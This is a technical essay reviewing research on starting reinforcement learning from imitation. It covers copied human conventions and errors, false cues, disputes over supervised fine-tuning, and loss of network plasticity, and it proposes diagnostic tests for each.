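- A program that copies human reasoning also copies its mistaken assumptions. One trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and only contact with reality would correct it.
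- AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, discovered new strategies in Go and chess that changed how people play.

The proposed remedy is *grounded* reward, a signal that comes from the results of an action, such as an exam score or the measured strength of a material.

The second point is the most convincing, but it concerns the reward, not the starting policy. A human judge who marks down every unfamiliar move will hold a learner back whether it began from random weights or from demonstrations. The first point concerns imitation with no RL afterwards. Neither point shows that starting from imitation lowers the level that later RL can reach. The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and Master is the most direct evidence on that claim, but it is confounded by other differences between the two systems.

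The leading recent example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" combines imitation with reinforcement learning (RL). AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through RL with a proof checker. Human proofs made up about a thousandth of the total, but they came first, when a learner most needs something to reinforce. The essay also quotes DeepSeek on the power of RL, although even DeepSeek-R1-Zero began from a model pretrained mostly on human text.

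Diplomacy poses a different problem because DORA lacked experience with people, even though self-play gave it plenty of experience and its reward came from the true result of the game. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data aren't exact opposites and that people can be part of a learner's environment. An agent that played enough games with people could presumably learn their conventions without demonstrations. But the Diplomacy tournament produced 200 games with people, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games against itself. When games with people are that scarce, recordings of human play are the practical way to learn how people behave.

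The essay also acknowledges that earlier RL agents, despite their successes in games, didn't make the leap from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems, and that human data gave later systems much of their breadth. It predicts that agents acting in the real world will recover the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, which was lost in the shift to human data.

In 2026 Silver is testing the idea more strictly than the essay demanded. According to *Learning from experience* (2026), he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with reported seed funding of around one billion dollars. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by investors in the company, Huang and Lin describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with no pretraining. Unlike AlphaProof, which started with human proofs, this system would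 have no human examples to start from. The funding shows only that investors think the system might work outside games. If it does, it will be much better evidence than AlphaGo Zero that general systems can learn without a human start.

The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with the essay's direction because fixed datasets only record the past. But learning from experience also requires reliable feedback. Such feedback is easy to get in Go, where the rules determine who won, and much harder to get when an agent must infer from a person's reactions whether it has helped.

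### When a convention is a cost and when it is part of the task

A human convention holds a learner back if the learner could do better by dropping it without anyone else having to change. The old backgammon opening and the familiar corner sequences in Go were examples. In such cases it makes sense to weaken the KL penalty as training goes on, or to use search or extra exploration to try moves that people neglect. Starting from imitation may still be useful for teaching the basics. StarCraft shows that a learner without that start may never get good enough to benefit from being free of human habits.

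A convention is part of the task if the reward depends on other people following it too. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Many rules for who goes first would work equally well if every driver followed them, but a car that invents its own rule will cause accidents, however well that rule works among copies of the car. Language is an even clearer case, because two programs could develop an efficient private code, but an assistant that answers in it is useless to its user. In such tasks, the designer wants the learner to stay near the demonstrated convention, but a self-play score can reward it for leaving.

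Many systems will deal with both people and copies of themselves. In the two-convention game, suppose a fraction $f$ of an agent's encounters are with copies and the rest with people who play A 95% of the time. An agent that always plays A earns $0.95 + 0.05f$ on average, and one that always plays B earns $0.10 + 1.9f$. B becomes the better choice once copies make up more than about 46% of encounters. An agent that can tell which kind of partner it has should play B with copies and A with people, which beats either fixed choice.

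The same task can also contain both kinds of convention. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a program that checks the final answer accepts any method that gets it right, including one that people wouldn't use. But the person reading the solution needs it to be in a language they understand. A penalty on the whole response applies to both the method and the language, so it can hold back useful new methods while it keeps the text readable. A separate reward for readable language, with a weaker penalty on everything else, is likely to work better.

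When it isn't obvious which kind of convention a task involves, the Diplomacy experiments suggest training at least two learners without demonstrations, using different seeds, and having each play with copies of itself, with the other learners, and with partners that act like people. If the learners do well in all three settings, they don't need the human convention. If each does well only with its own copies, the task has several incompatible conventions, and the learner should keep the one its future partners use. If they do badly even against fixed opponents that require no cooperation, as the StarCraft learner did, they probably haven't explored enough for the results to show anything about conventions.

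Programs trained on human games can stand in for people in most of these tests. DORA scored 11% among SearchBots and 13% among people, so the substitutes gave a good estimate in that case. Testing the final agent with people is still worthwhile, because an agent can learn to rely on mistakes that only the substitutes make.

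## Finding errors copied from the demonstrations

A human convention can be worth keeping because other people follow it, but a learner would do better without a copied error even if nobody else changed. Imitation can introduce systematic errors in three ways. The demonstrator may repeatedly make the same mistake, such as multiplying where a problem calls for division. The clone may respond to a *false cue*, something that accompanied the demonstrator's actions without causing them. Or the clone may learn habits that work only on the tasks in the training data.

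Random mistakes in the demonstrations matter less than consistent ones. If a demonstrator presses the wrong button a random 20% of the time, a clone that always takes its most likely action will press the right one. But if the demonstrator gets a certain kind of situation wrong every time, the clone has no correct examples to learn from.

### Three conditions for correction

RL can correct a copied error under three conditions:

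- The error lowers the reward.
- The learner sometimes acts differently in the same situation.
- Training can trace the difference in reward to that action.

A copied error doesn't lower the reward if the reward comes from the people whose judgment the learner copied. Suppose reviewers give papers on an unfashionable subject 5 out of 10 when the papers deserve 8, and a model learns to do the same. If RL then rewards agreement with those reviewers, a rating of 5 gets a higher reward than a rating of 8. More exploration won't help, because every time the model tries an 8, training makes that rating less likely.

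The second condition can fail even if the demonstrations contain plenty of the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that clones the driver can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake because the light is off. Suppose it still brakes for a pedestrian once in 10,000 attempts. With eight attempts per GRPO group, only about one group in 1,250 contains an attempt in which it brakes. In the other groups, all eight attempts end in the same crash, so the network learns nothing from them.

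The third condition tends to fail on long tasks. Suppose a customer-service agent has copied the habit of not confirming the customer's travel date, which lowers its success rate from 52% to 50%. It asks for confirmation in only 1% of conversations. Measuring the 2-point difference with a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,500 conversations in which the agent asks, or 250,000 in total. GRPO also gives every action in a conversation the same advantage, so the question often gets credit or blame for something that happened much later. On average the updates favor asking, but noise can hide this for a long time.

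### Planting mistakes in the demonstrations

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted errors in demonstrations to see what RL does with them. They used the 1-billion-parameter base model OLMo-2-1B and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. From wrong answers in a trial run, they identified six common kinds of error, including arithmetic slips, wrong operators and forgotten steps. A program then inserted one kind of error into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything that followed. Some versions kept the wrong reasoning but restored the right final answer, and others changed only the final answer.

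This gave 360 faulty training sets, with between 10% and 100% of the demonstrations corrupted, and one clean set. The models trained on these sets then all went through the same GRPO. Before RL, the model trained on clean demonstrations solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts, while those trained only on corrupted demonstrations averaged 13.8%. After RL, the averages were about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst starting model finished only 1.8 points below the clean one.

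Conditions here favored correction because wrong answers earned no correctness reward, the problems were short, and the models still solved some of them. Before RL, the worst starting model solved only about 0.04% of problems within two attempts, but at that rate its 320,000 training rollouts would still have included roughly 60 successes. The base model could already do some arithmetic, so RL may have mostly recovered an ability that SFT had suppressed.

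The experiment measured the accuracy of final answers, not how often the planted errors occurred. When the demonstrations paired wrong reasoning with a right answer, a model could copy the reasoning without losing reward. Models that started from these demonstrations also recovered their accuracy, but this doesn't show that their reasoning improved.

Other work suggests that such flaws can last. *FAPO* (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning behind correct answers and found unreliable steps in 20–40% of them across several models. In a simulation of training, the share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. At that share, an increase in accuracy from 20% to 60% would raise correct answers with flawed reasoning from 6% to 18% of all rollouts. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that on problems that resisted RL, the reasoning behind the occasional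 correct answer stayed poor throughout training. Both results show that a reward for the final answer can leave flawed reasoning in place, though neither shows that the flaws came from demonstrations.

Misra and colleagues also tried tiny SFT sets of three-line sums, some with wrong totals such as 655 + 115 = 26. After RL, a model trained on eight wrong sums scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for thousands of full, correct solutions and 35.0% for RL without SFT. The test required an exact answer format, which the model could learn from either wrong or correct sums. But eight correct sums led to only 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better training than correct ones, so results probably varied a lot between runs.

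*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The demonstrations showed useful habits such as checking intermediate results. After RL, the model did equally well whether the demonstrated solutions were right or wrong. Demonstrations can therefore teach useful habits even if their answers are wrong, as long as answers can be checked reliably during RL.

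### Training research judgment on reviews, then on citations

A reliable check is much harder to find for judgments of research. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on expert reviews and ratings of 16,861 AI papers. They then applied GRPO with a reward based on how often other papers later cited each paper:

$$R = 10 - 1.8\,|r - \hat c|$$

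where $r$ is the model's rating out of 10 and $\hat c$ is the number of citations divided by 5, with a maximum of 10. The model earns a bonus of 4 if it gives at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. Suppose reviewers gave a paper 5 and it later received 40 citations, so that $\hat c$ is 8. Copying the reviewers earns 4.6, while a rating of 8 earns 10. If the reviewers' rating were the target instead, those two rewards would be reversed.

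The test used papers that conferences had rejected but that later appeared elsewhere. The table shows how well different ratings ranked the 1,000 most-cited of these papers. The models in the last three rows started from the model trained on reviews.

| Source of the rating | Rank correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.492 |
| SFT on reviews | 0.681 |
| Then supervised training to predict citations | 0.721 |
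| Then supervised training to pick the more-cited of two papers | 0.738 |
| Then GRPO with the citation reward | 0.776 |

The clone probably did better than the reviewers partly because it averaged out their random disagreements. The test also disadvantaged the reviewers because conferences had rejected all of these papers, often for low ratings, so the ratings varied less.

Supervised training on citations produced more than half of the final gain over the clone, so the new target seems to have mattered at least as much as RL. The gain from GRPO also depended on using groups of four. With groups of two or eight, the correlation was only 0.675 or 0.693, close to the clone's. Rasool and colleagues didn't measure how much results varied between seeds. The model may also have learned during pretraining which papers became famous. On 218 papers that first appeared after its pretraining cutoff,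 GRPO raised the correlation by less, from 0.601 to 0.651.

Most of the undervaluation remained. Of the 211 papers with at least 29 citations, reviewers rated 1.4% at 7 or higher, the clone 4.3%, and the GRPO model 9.5%. No run applied the citation reward without SFT on reviews, so the experiment can't show whether the copied judgment helped RL or held it back.

Citations aren't fully independent of reviewers either, because they come from the same research community. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes citation counts as a "community verdict" and uses them to train a judge, which then rewards another model for its research ideas. Comparing papers from the same field and year reduces some biases. But if a whole community neglects a good idea, the idea's ratings and citation counts will both be too low. Checking whether a result replicates, or whether a method works on new data,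 would be a more independent test.

### False cues

De Haan and colleagues call the brake-light problem *causal confusion*. They tested it by giving clones an extra input showing the demonstrator's previous action. In the video game Pong, clones with this input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. A competent demonstrator's previous action is a good guide to its next one, but the input becomes unreliable once it includes the clone's own mistakes.

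They also cite an experiment in a driving simulator in which a clone that saw the car's past path predicted the demonstrator better than one that didn't, but covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, also characterize causal confusion as good prediction combined with poor performance. Validation loss, which was useful for choosing a language-model checkpoint, can therefore favor a clone that relies on a false cue.

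Reward can reveal which cues matter. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate while hiding random subsets of its inputs. Thirty inputs have about a billion possible subsets, so the researchers gave each input one weight and estimated the weights from the total reward of trial episodes. On two simple control tasks, this found the true cues within tens of episodes. A method that learns to match the demonstrator's behavior by trial and error took about 1,500 episodes on one of these tasks.

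The search was fast because the network already contained policies that ignored the false cue, so reward was needed only to choose among them. Ordinary RL has to find such a policy by chance and then strengthen it. It also can't remove a false cue that stays reliable during training. If a robot associates its movements with one camera angle and RL uses the same angle throughout, the association doesn't reduce reward until someone moves the camera.

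This problem takes many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies clones that repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) also describes cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped, and robots that largely ignore changes to their instructions. Researchers disagree about whether to call this causal confusion, since some attribute such failures to the clone reaching unfamiliar situations. According to the 2026 paper, the known remedies are either specific to one form or expensive, and the problem remains unsolved.

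### Habits that work only on the training tasks

RL may strengthen a habit that helps only on the training tasks, because the habit doesn't reduce the reward there. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found signs of this on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated airline and retail tasks in which an agent talks to customers, uses software tools and must follow company policy. They compared two ways for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to learn from a larger expert model, Gemma 4 31B.

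For the distilled start, the smaller model learned to copy the expert's complete successful attempts. For the critique start, the smaller model attempted the tasks itself, and the expert marked each turn using the reference solution. When a turn was wrong, the smaller model learned to write the expert's explanation of the mistake, followed by the corrected action. Zeng and colleagues then ran 300 steps of GRPO from each start and from the original model.

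The distilled start reached a higher training reward than the original model, but its success on held-out tasks fell back to the original model's level. The critique start finished about five points above both. It needed only about 60 steps to match the best held-out result of the run that started from the original model.

Before RL, the original model solved 47.8% of held-out tasks, the distilled model 53.3%, and the model trained on critiques 60.3%. The distilled model therefore lost its advantage during RL, and the model trained on critiques probably lost some of its lead too. Zeng and colleagues suggest that distillation taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then amplified. This fits the results, but they didn't identify any such pattern.

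The experiment also doesn't show that the critiques themselves caused the difference after RL. The critique start trained on the model's own attempts, and its expert had access to the reference solutions. A start trained on the same attempts with only the corrected actions would have been a better comparison, but it was tested only without RL, where it scored 52.1%, against 60.3% with critiques. The critiques therefore probably help. The RL comparison covers one small model and one benchmark.

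On WebShop, a simulated online store, copying the expert caused a more obvious error. The distilled models kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. They succeeded on 15–19% of tasks, compared with 24–43% for the original models and 53% for the expert. Zeng and colleagues didn't try RL on these models, but it could probably correct this error. Searching without buying earns no reward, and if each task had a 15% success rate, 73% of groups of eight attempts would include a successful purchase.

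RL can also strengthen the wrong habit when a model has learned more than one. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), small models learned to write math solutions in several styles during pretraining, and RL usually made one style dominant. In one case it favored solutions in ordinary language, even though solutions written as code had been more accurate at the start.

### The dispute over "pseudo reasoning"

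Chen and colleagues blame copied reasoning habits for the damage SFT did to their vision-language models before RL began. They argue that SFT teaches "pseudo reasoning paths", which are long, hesitant and uninformative steps that resemble an expert's reasoning and limit what RL can explore. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (December 2025), Yu, He and colleagues challenged this view with experiments in which SFT usually helped the same families of models.

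The table shows average accuracy on mathematics problems with images. The two projects used different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Model | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B, base | 30.7% | 25.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | 31.4% | 34.7% |
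| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.2% | 55.2% |

Yu and colleagues also tested DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces tied groups. SFT raised the final score by 7.0 points for the weakest model but made almost no difference for the strongest (55.9% against 56.0%). They think this is because weak models rarely find correct answers without SFT, which is the coverage problem again.

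The disagreement most likely comes from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each image, then had DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, reason from the description. They kept the examples whose final answers were right. Their models therefore learned to imitate reasoning produced without the image. For their smaller SFT sets, they also chose the examples that were hardest for similar models to predict. Yu and colleagues instead used correct solutions from larger Qwen models that could process the images and probably reasoned more like the models being trained.

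Chen and colleagues' results cast some doubt on their explanation. The demonstrations that lowered their 3-billion-parameter model's score before RL were chosen to exclude phrases of self-correction, such as "wait". SFT on 55,000 examples that contained such phrases lowered the score to 21.3%. This was about as much damage as 25,000 examples without the phrases had done, and less than 126,000 without them had done. Copied self-correction therefore can't be the main cause, although other features of R1's style could be.

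RL also didn't repair the damage in their runs. The model that started from 10,000 SFT examples went from a training reward of about 0.20 to 0.35, while the model that started without SFT went from 0.05 to 0.5. But their main GRPO runs lasted only 49 steps, and longer training might have repaired the damage.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the data's source more directly by comparing SFT on their Qwen solutions with SFT on solutions from a different source, which caused larger losses on general image benchmarks. They didn't include later RL in that comparison. A decisive experiment would fine-tune copies of one model on each project's demonstrations, then run the same RL on both. For now, the evidence supports a warning about demonstrations from an expert that reasons very differently from the model or has different information, but not a general rule against SFT for vision-language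 models.

### How to search for copied errors

Held-out tasks can reveal habits that don't show up in the training reward. These tasks should differ from the training tasks in ways that will matter in use, such as new customers, stores or company policies. It helps to test both the imitation start and the control start before and after RL. If the imitation start earns more training reward than the control but does no better on held-out tasks, it may have copied habits specific to the training tasks. The control is essential because RL can also overfit without imitation. In some of Yu and colleagues' runs without SFT, the training reward kept rising while held-out accuracy fell, and SFT reduced the problem.

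One can test for a false cue by changing the suspected cue while keeping the right action the same, for example by covering the dashboard light, moving the camera or removing the record of past actions. If the policy then acts differently, it was relying on the cue. The reverse test is to change the instruction but not the scene and see whether the robot's actions change. An input is also suspect if the policy predicts the demonstrator less accurately without it but performs better.

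Planted errors show whether a training setup can correct mistakes of a known kind:

1. Choose an error that a program can recognize, such as using the wrong unit, and insert it into some demonstrations for a test copy of the model. Train a second copy on the clean demonstrations.
2. Run the same RL from both copies, and count the error itself as well as measuring the final score.
3. Repeat the test with a version of the error that doesn't change the final answer. If only that version survives, the reward needs to check intermediate steps.
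4. If an error that does lower the reward survives, count how often the model avoids it. If it almost never does, add demonstrations of the right action. If it does so fairly often, start many rollouts just before the decision, so that earlier events don't obscure its effect.

An error that is easy to plant may also be easier to remove than one the demonstrator makes naturally, so passing this test is only partly reassuring.

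Comparing the learner's wrong answers with the demonstrator's can reveal natural errors that were copied. Failing the same tasks is weak evidence of copying, since those tasks may just be hard, so the comparison should count identical wrong answers. Suppose the demonstrator gets 200 of 1,000 held-out tasks wrong. If the model trained from imitation gives the same wrong answer on 60 of them and the control does so on 20, imitation probably accounts for about 40 of the shared errors. The answer key must come from a source other than the demonstrator, or the shared errors will be marked correct.

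Repeating the count after RL shows whether those errors are disappearing. If the training reward has risen but the number of shared errors hasn't fallen, the next step is to score some of those wrong answers with the training reward. If they score as well as the correct answers, more RL won't remove them until the reward changes.

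## Testing whether the network can still learn

A learner can keep a copied error because the reward doesn't penalize it or because the learner never tries anything else. The network may also have lost *plasticity*, meaning that it learns less from good new data than a fresh network would. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which destroys old skills, and from poor exploration, which prevents the learner from collecting good data.

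Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measure plasticity directly. They copy the network, train the copy for 2,000 steps to fit a randomly generated target, and record the loss that remains. They repeat this for several targets and define the plasticity of a network with weights $\theta$ as

$$P(\theta) = b - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta^*)\big]$$

where $\theta^*$ are the copy's weights after this extra training, $\ell$ is the remaining loss, and $b$ is the loss from always predicting the target's average. If $b$ is 1 and the remaining loss is 0.1 for a fresh network but 0.4 for the same network after long training, plasticity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6.

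### What can go wrong inside a network

Some units may stop working. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the input to such a unit is negative for every example, no gradient passes through it and ordinary training can't revive it. Lyle and colleagues caused this by training a small network to memorize random labels for images of digits and then reshuffling the labels. The optimizer, Adam, divides a recent average of the gradient by a slower-moving estimate of its size. After the reshuffle, the gradient grew faster than the estimate, so the updates became far too large and shut off most of the units. Adjusting Adam's settings prevented this. The switch from demonstrations to reward is also abrupt, so resetting the optimizer and raising the learning rate gradually when RL begins is probably safer.

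Growing weights can also slow learning. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant barely changes the output, so an update's effect depends on its size relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the effective step size as $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$ for plain gradient descent and $\eta/\|\theta\|$ for Adam, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\|\theta\|$ is the size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective step falls to a quarter with gradient descent and to half with Adam.

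Another possible cause is sharper *curvature*, meaning that the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. Suppose one weight is at distance $w$ from its best value and the loss is $cw^2/2$, where $c$ is the curvature. Each update multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance shrinks by 10% per step if the curvature is 1, but doubles if the curvature is 30. High curvature therefore requires a smaller learning rate, which slows progress in directions where the curvature is lower. In the 2023 experiments, Lyle and colleagues compared gradient descent with random steps of the same size from the same starting weights. The sharpest curvature grew much faster under gradient descent, so the harm came more from training itself than from moving away from the initial weights.

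The last proposed cause is a loss of independent *features*, the internal signals from which a network computes its output. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) estimates the number of independent features by feeding 1,000 game screens through a network and counting the directions in which its features vary noticeably. The paper found that this count, the *feature rank*, mattered for how well a pretrained network supported later RL on Atari games. Because the pretrained part was frozen during RL, the result shows that poor features limit a policy, but not whether the network could have learned better ones.

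None of these measurements reliably predicts plasticity on its own. Lyle and colleagues trained 128 RL agents and found that weight size, feature rank, the rank of the weight matrices and the number of inactive units each correlated with higher plasticity on some tasks and lower plasticity on others. They found more support for the curvature of the loss landscape as an explanation. As training went on, networks took longer to fit new targets but didn't level off at a higher loss, which suggests that the landscape became harder to optimize more than that the networks got stuck in poor solutions.

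### From warm starts to primacy bias

Much of this research goes back to Ash and Adams's *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They trained an image classifier on a random half of a dataset until it converged, then continued training this "warm-started" network on the full dataset. A control network started from random weights and trained on the full dataset from the beginning. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new ones. With an 18-layer network and the Adam optimizer, it scored 74.4% against the control's 78.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and 35.0% against 41.4% on the harder CIFAR-100. On photographs of house numbers, the gap was only 0.1 percentage points.

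This *warm-start problem* appeared even after a few epochs on the first half. It resembles an imitation start because the network first fits a limited dataset and then has to learn from a broader one. The warm-started network could still fit the new data but generalized worse, so training loss alone would have missed the problem. A plasticity test for an imitation start should therefore include held-out tasks.

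*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect within RL. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using a method that stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. In one condition, the agent collected 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then trained normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million further data points. The experiment used no demonstrations, but training a policy for many passes over a small demonstration set before RL is similar.

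A damaged agent may also collect bad data, so the team tested whether the data were the problem. After an agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly, they gave its replay buffer to a fresh copy of the agent. The fresh agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the stored data were evidently good enough and the first agent's networks had failed to learn from them. However, the fresh agent also collected its own data, which may explain part of its success.

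Nikishin and colleagues call this harm from early experience *primacy bias*. To counter it, they periodically reinitialize some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. This raised an RL method's typical score across a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested a much longer sequence of changes. A network learned to tell two kinds of image apart in each of 2,000 successive tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a simple linear model. With smaller learning rates, accuracy rose over the early tasks before declining.

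*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examined PPO, which learns only from the current policy's rollouts. In each round, the agent trained on 100 new small mazes. A network that kept its weights did worse in later rounds than one that restarted from random weights each time, even though all the mazes came from the same distribution.

These experiments show that earlier training can make RL less effective even when good data are available. But most of them involve small networks and many changes of task, whereas switching from imitation to RL involves one major change, to a task closely related to the demonstrations. Primacy bias also depends heavily on how often the learner reuses its data, and GRPO usually makes few updates on each batch of rollouts. The finding most likely to apply to RL after imitation is that training for a long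 time on a small fixed dataset can make later RL less effective.

### Evidence from large language models

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model. The base model kept improving as pretraining went from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the later checkpoint scored up to 3 points lower than the earlier one on a test of that skill and about 2 points lower on science questions. The team didn't see this drop in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

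Poor exploration caused by low entropy can't explain the decline, because supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answers. The decline isn't simply a loss of plasticity either. Springer and colleagues found that, in smaller models, longer pretraining makes existing abilities more fragile, so the same amount of random noise in the weights, or fine-tuning at the same learning rate, damages them more. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill but increased the damage to some old ones.

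A simplified linear model shows how this can happen. It learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but if noise of size $\gamma$ later disturbs the weights, having learned the feature also adds at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Learning weak features, with $\sigma < 2d\gamma^2$, therefore raises the loss overall once the weights are disturbed.

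Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity more directly. They trained models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which the model hadn't seen, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline began after roughly

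$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Extrapolating the fitted curve gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes aren't necessary. Again, no internal measurement explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, for example, the average weight was shrinking while plasticity fell.

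Pretraining damage affects both the control start and the imitation start, so it can't by itself explain a gap between them. SFT uses far less text than pretraining, so if the fitted curve applies to SFT, one pass over new demonstrations should do little harm. The curve doesn't cover repeating a few thousand examples dozens of times.

### Plasticity between SFT and RL

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such repetition by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs, then running the same GRPO from each checkpoint. Each score below is the average of the model's results on mathematics and its results on other subjects. The last row shows results with a repair that Liu and colleagues call Rejuvenation.

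| Start | Entropy before RL | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, then repair | not reported | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain after 32 epochs to a loss of plasticity, which they define as the ability to improve under reward. By that definition, a network that can still learn but never samples a better answer also lacks plasticity. The fall in entropy makes this failure to sample better answers a serious alternative explanation for the smaller gain.

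Their best evidence for a fault in the network is that the overtrained model had larger gradients during RL, yet its weights moved less. If tied rewards were the whole problem, the gradients should have been smaller. Sharp curvature could produce this pattern by making successive updates point in conflicting directions. But sampling noise can also make individual gradients large without moving the weights far in any one direction, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

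The repair first averages the overtrained model's weights with the corresponding base-model weights. It then finds the tokens where SFT most changed the model's confidence, identifies the units that contribute most to those predictions, and resets them to their base-model values. Averaging alone raised the score after RL from 14.9 to 17.0. Since the repair is designed to restore varied outputs as well as move the weights, its success doesn't show which mattered.

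The effect was also less clear on customer-service tasks with Qwen3-8B. Starting from the overtrained model led to a lower final score than starting from the moderately trained one on retail tasks (70.3% vs. 78.3%), but a higher one on airline tasks (19.9% vs. 16.1%).

### A robot that adapted slowly

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar puzzle with OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They froze the original model and trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. One run used PPO to continue training an adapter that had already been trained on demonstrations. Another started with a new adapter and added a KL penalty for departing from the SFT policy. The penalty faded to zero by step 300,000.

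| Training | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar actions | Unfamiliar instructions | Unfamiliar visuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% |
| PPO from the SFT adapter, 1 million steps | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% |
| PPO from a new adapter, 1 million steps | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% |
| PPO from a new adapter, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% |

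Starting from the SFT adapter helped in most categories, but it left the robot far behind on tests that required unfamiliar actions. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the adapter had become harder to change. Low entropy or a bad critic could also explain the result.

The run with the KL penalty shows that the SFT policy contained useful guidance. Its success is consistent with the old adapter being the problem, but a new adapter may also have left more room for exploration. The results are only weak evidence of lost plasticity, because each method was run with one or two training seeds and even the control was trained on a few demonstrations.

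### The supervised refit test

Supervised training on examples of the better behavior can separate the two explanations, low entropy and a damaged network. As with training on the moves that tree search prefers, it produces a large gradient toward the right action even if the policy rarely takes that action. Low entropy therefore does little to slow supervised training, but in a damaged network those gradients would still produce little lasting improvement.

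The test works as follows:

1. Collect trajectories that earn more reward than the stuck policy does on the RL training tasks. They can come from a stronger policy, a search, people, or the control run if it did better. Set some tasks aside.
2. Copy the imitation start, the stuck policy and the control start. Train all three copies on these trajectories with a fresh optimizer and the same number of updates, and try several learning rates for each.
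3. Compare how quickly and how far the loss falls on both the training and held-out trajectories, and measure reward on the held-out tasks.
4. Run RL from the refitted copy of the stuck policy, without changing the reward or other settings, and see whether it improves on its score right after the refit.

If the stuck policy's network fits the trajectories about as well as the control and then improves with further RL, exploration was the problem. If it can't fit them at any reasonable learning rate while the control can, it has lost plasticity. Comparing the stuck network with the imitation-trained network that RL started from shows whether the damage came from imitation or from the later RL. If none of the networks can fit the trajectories, the trajectories may be too hard or too unlike the models' own behavior.

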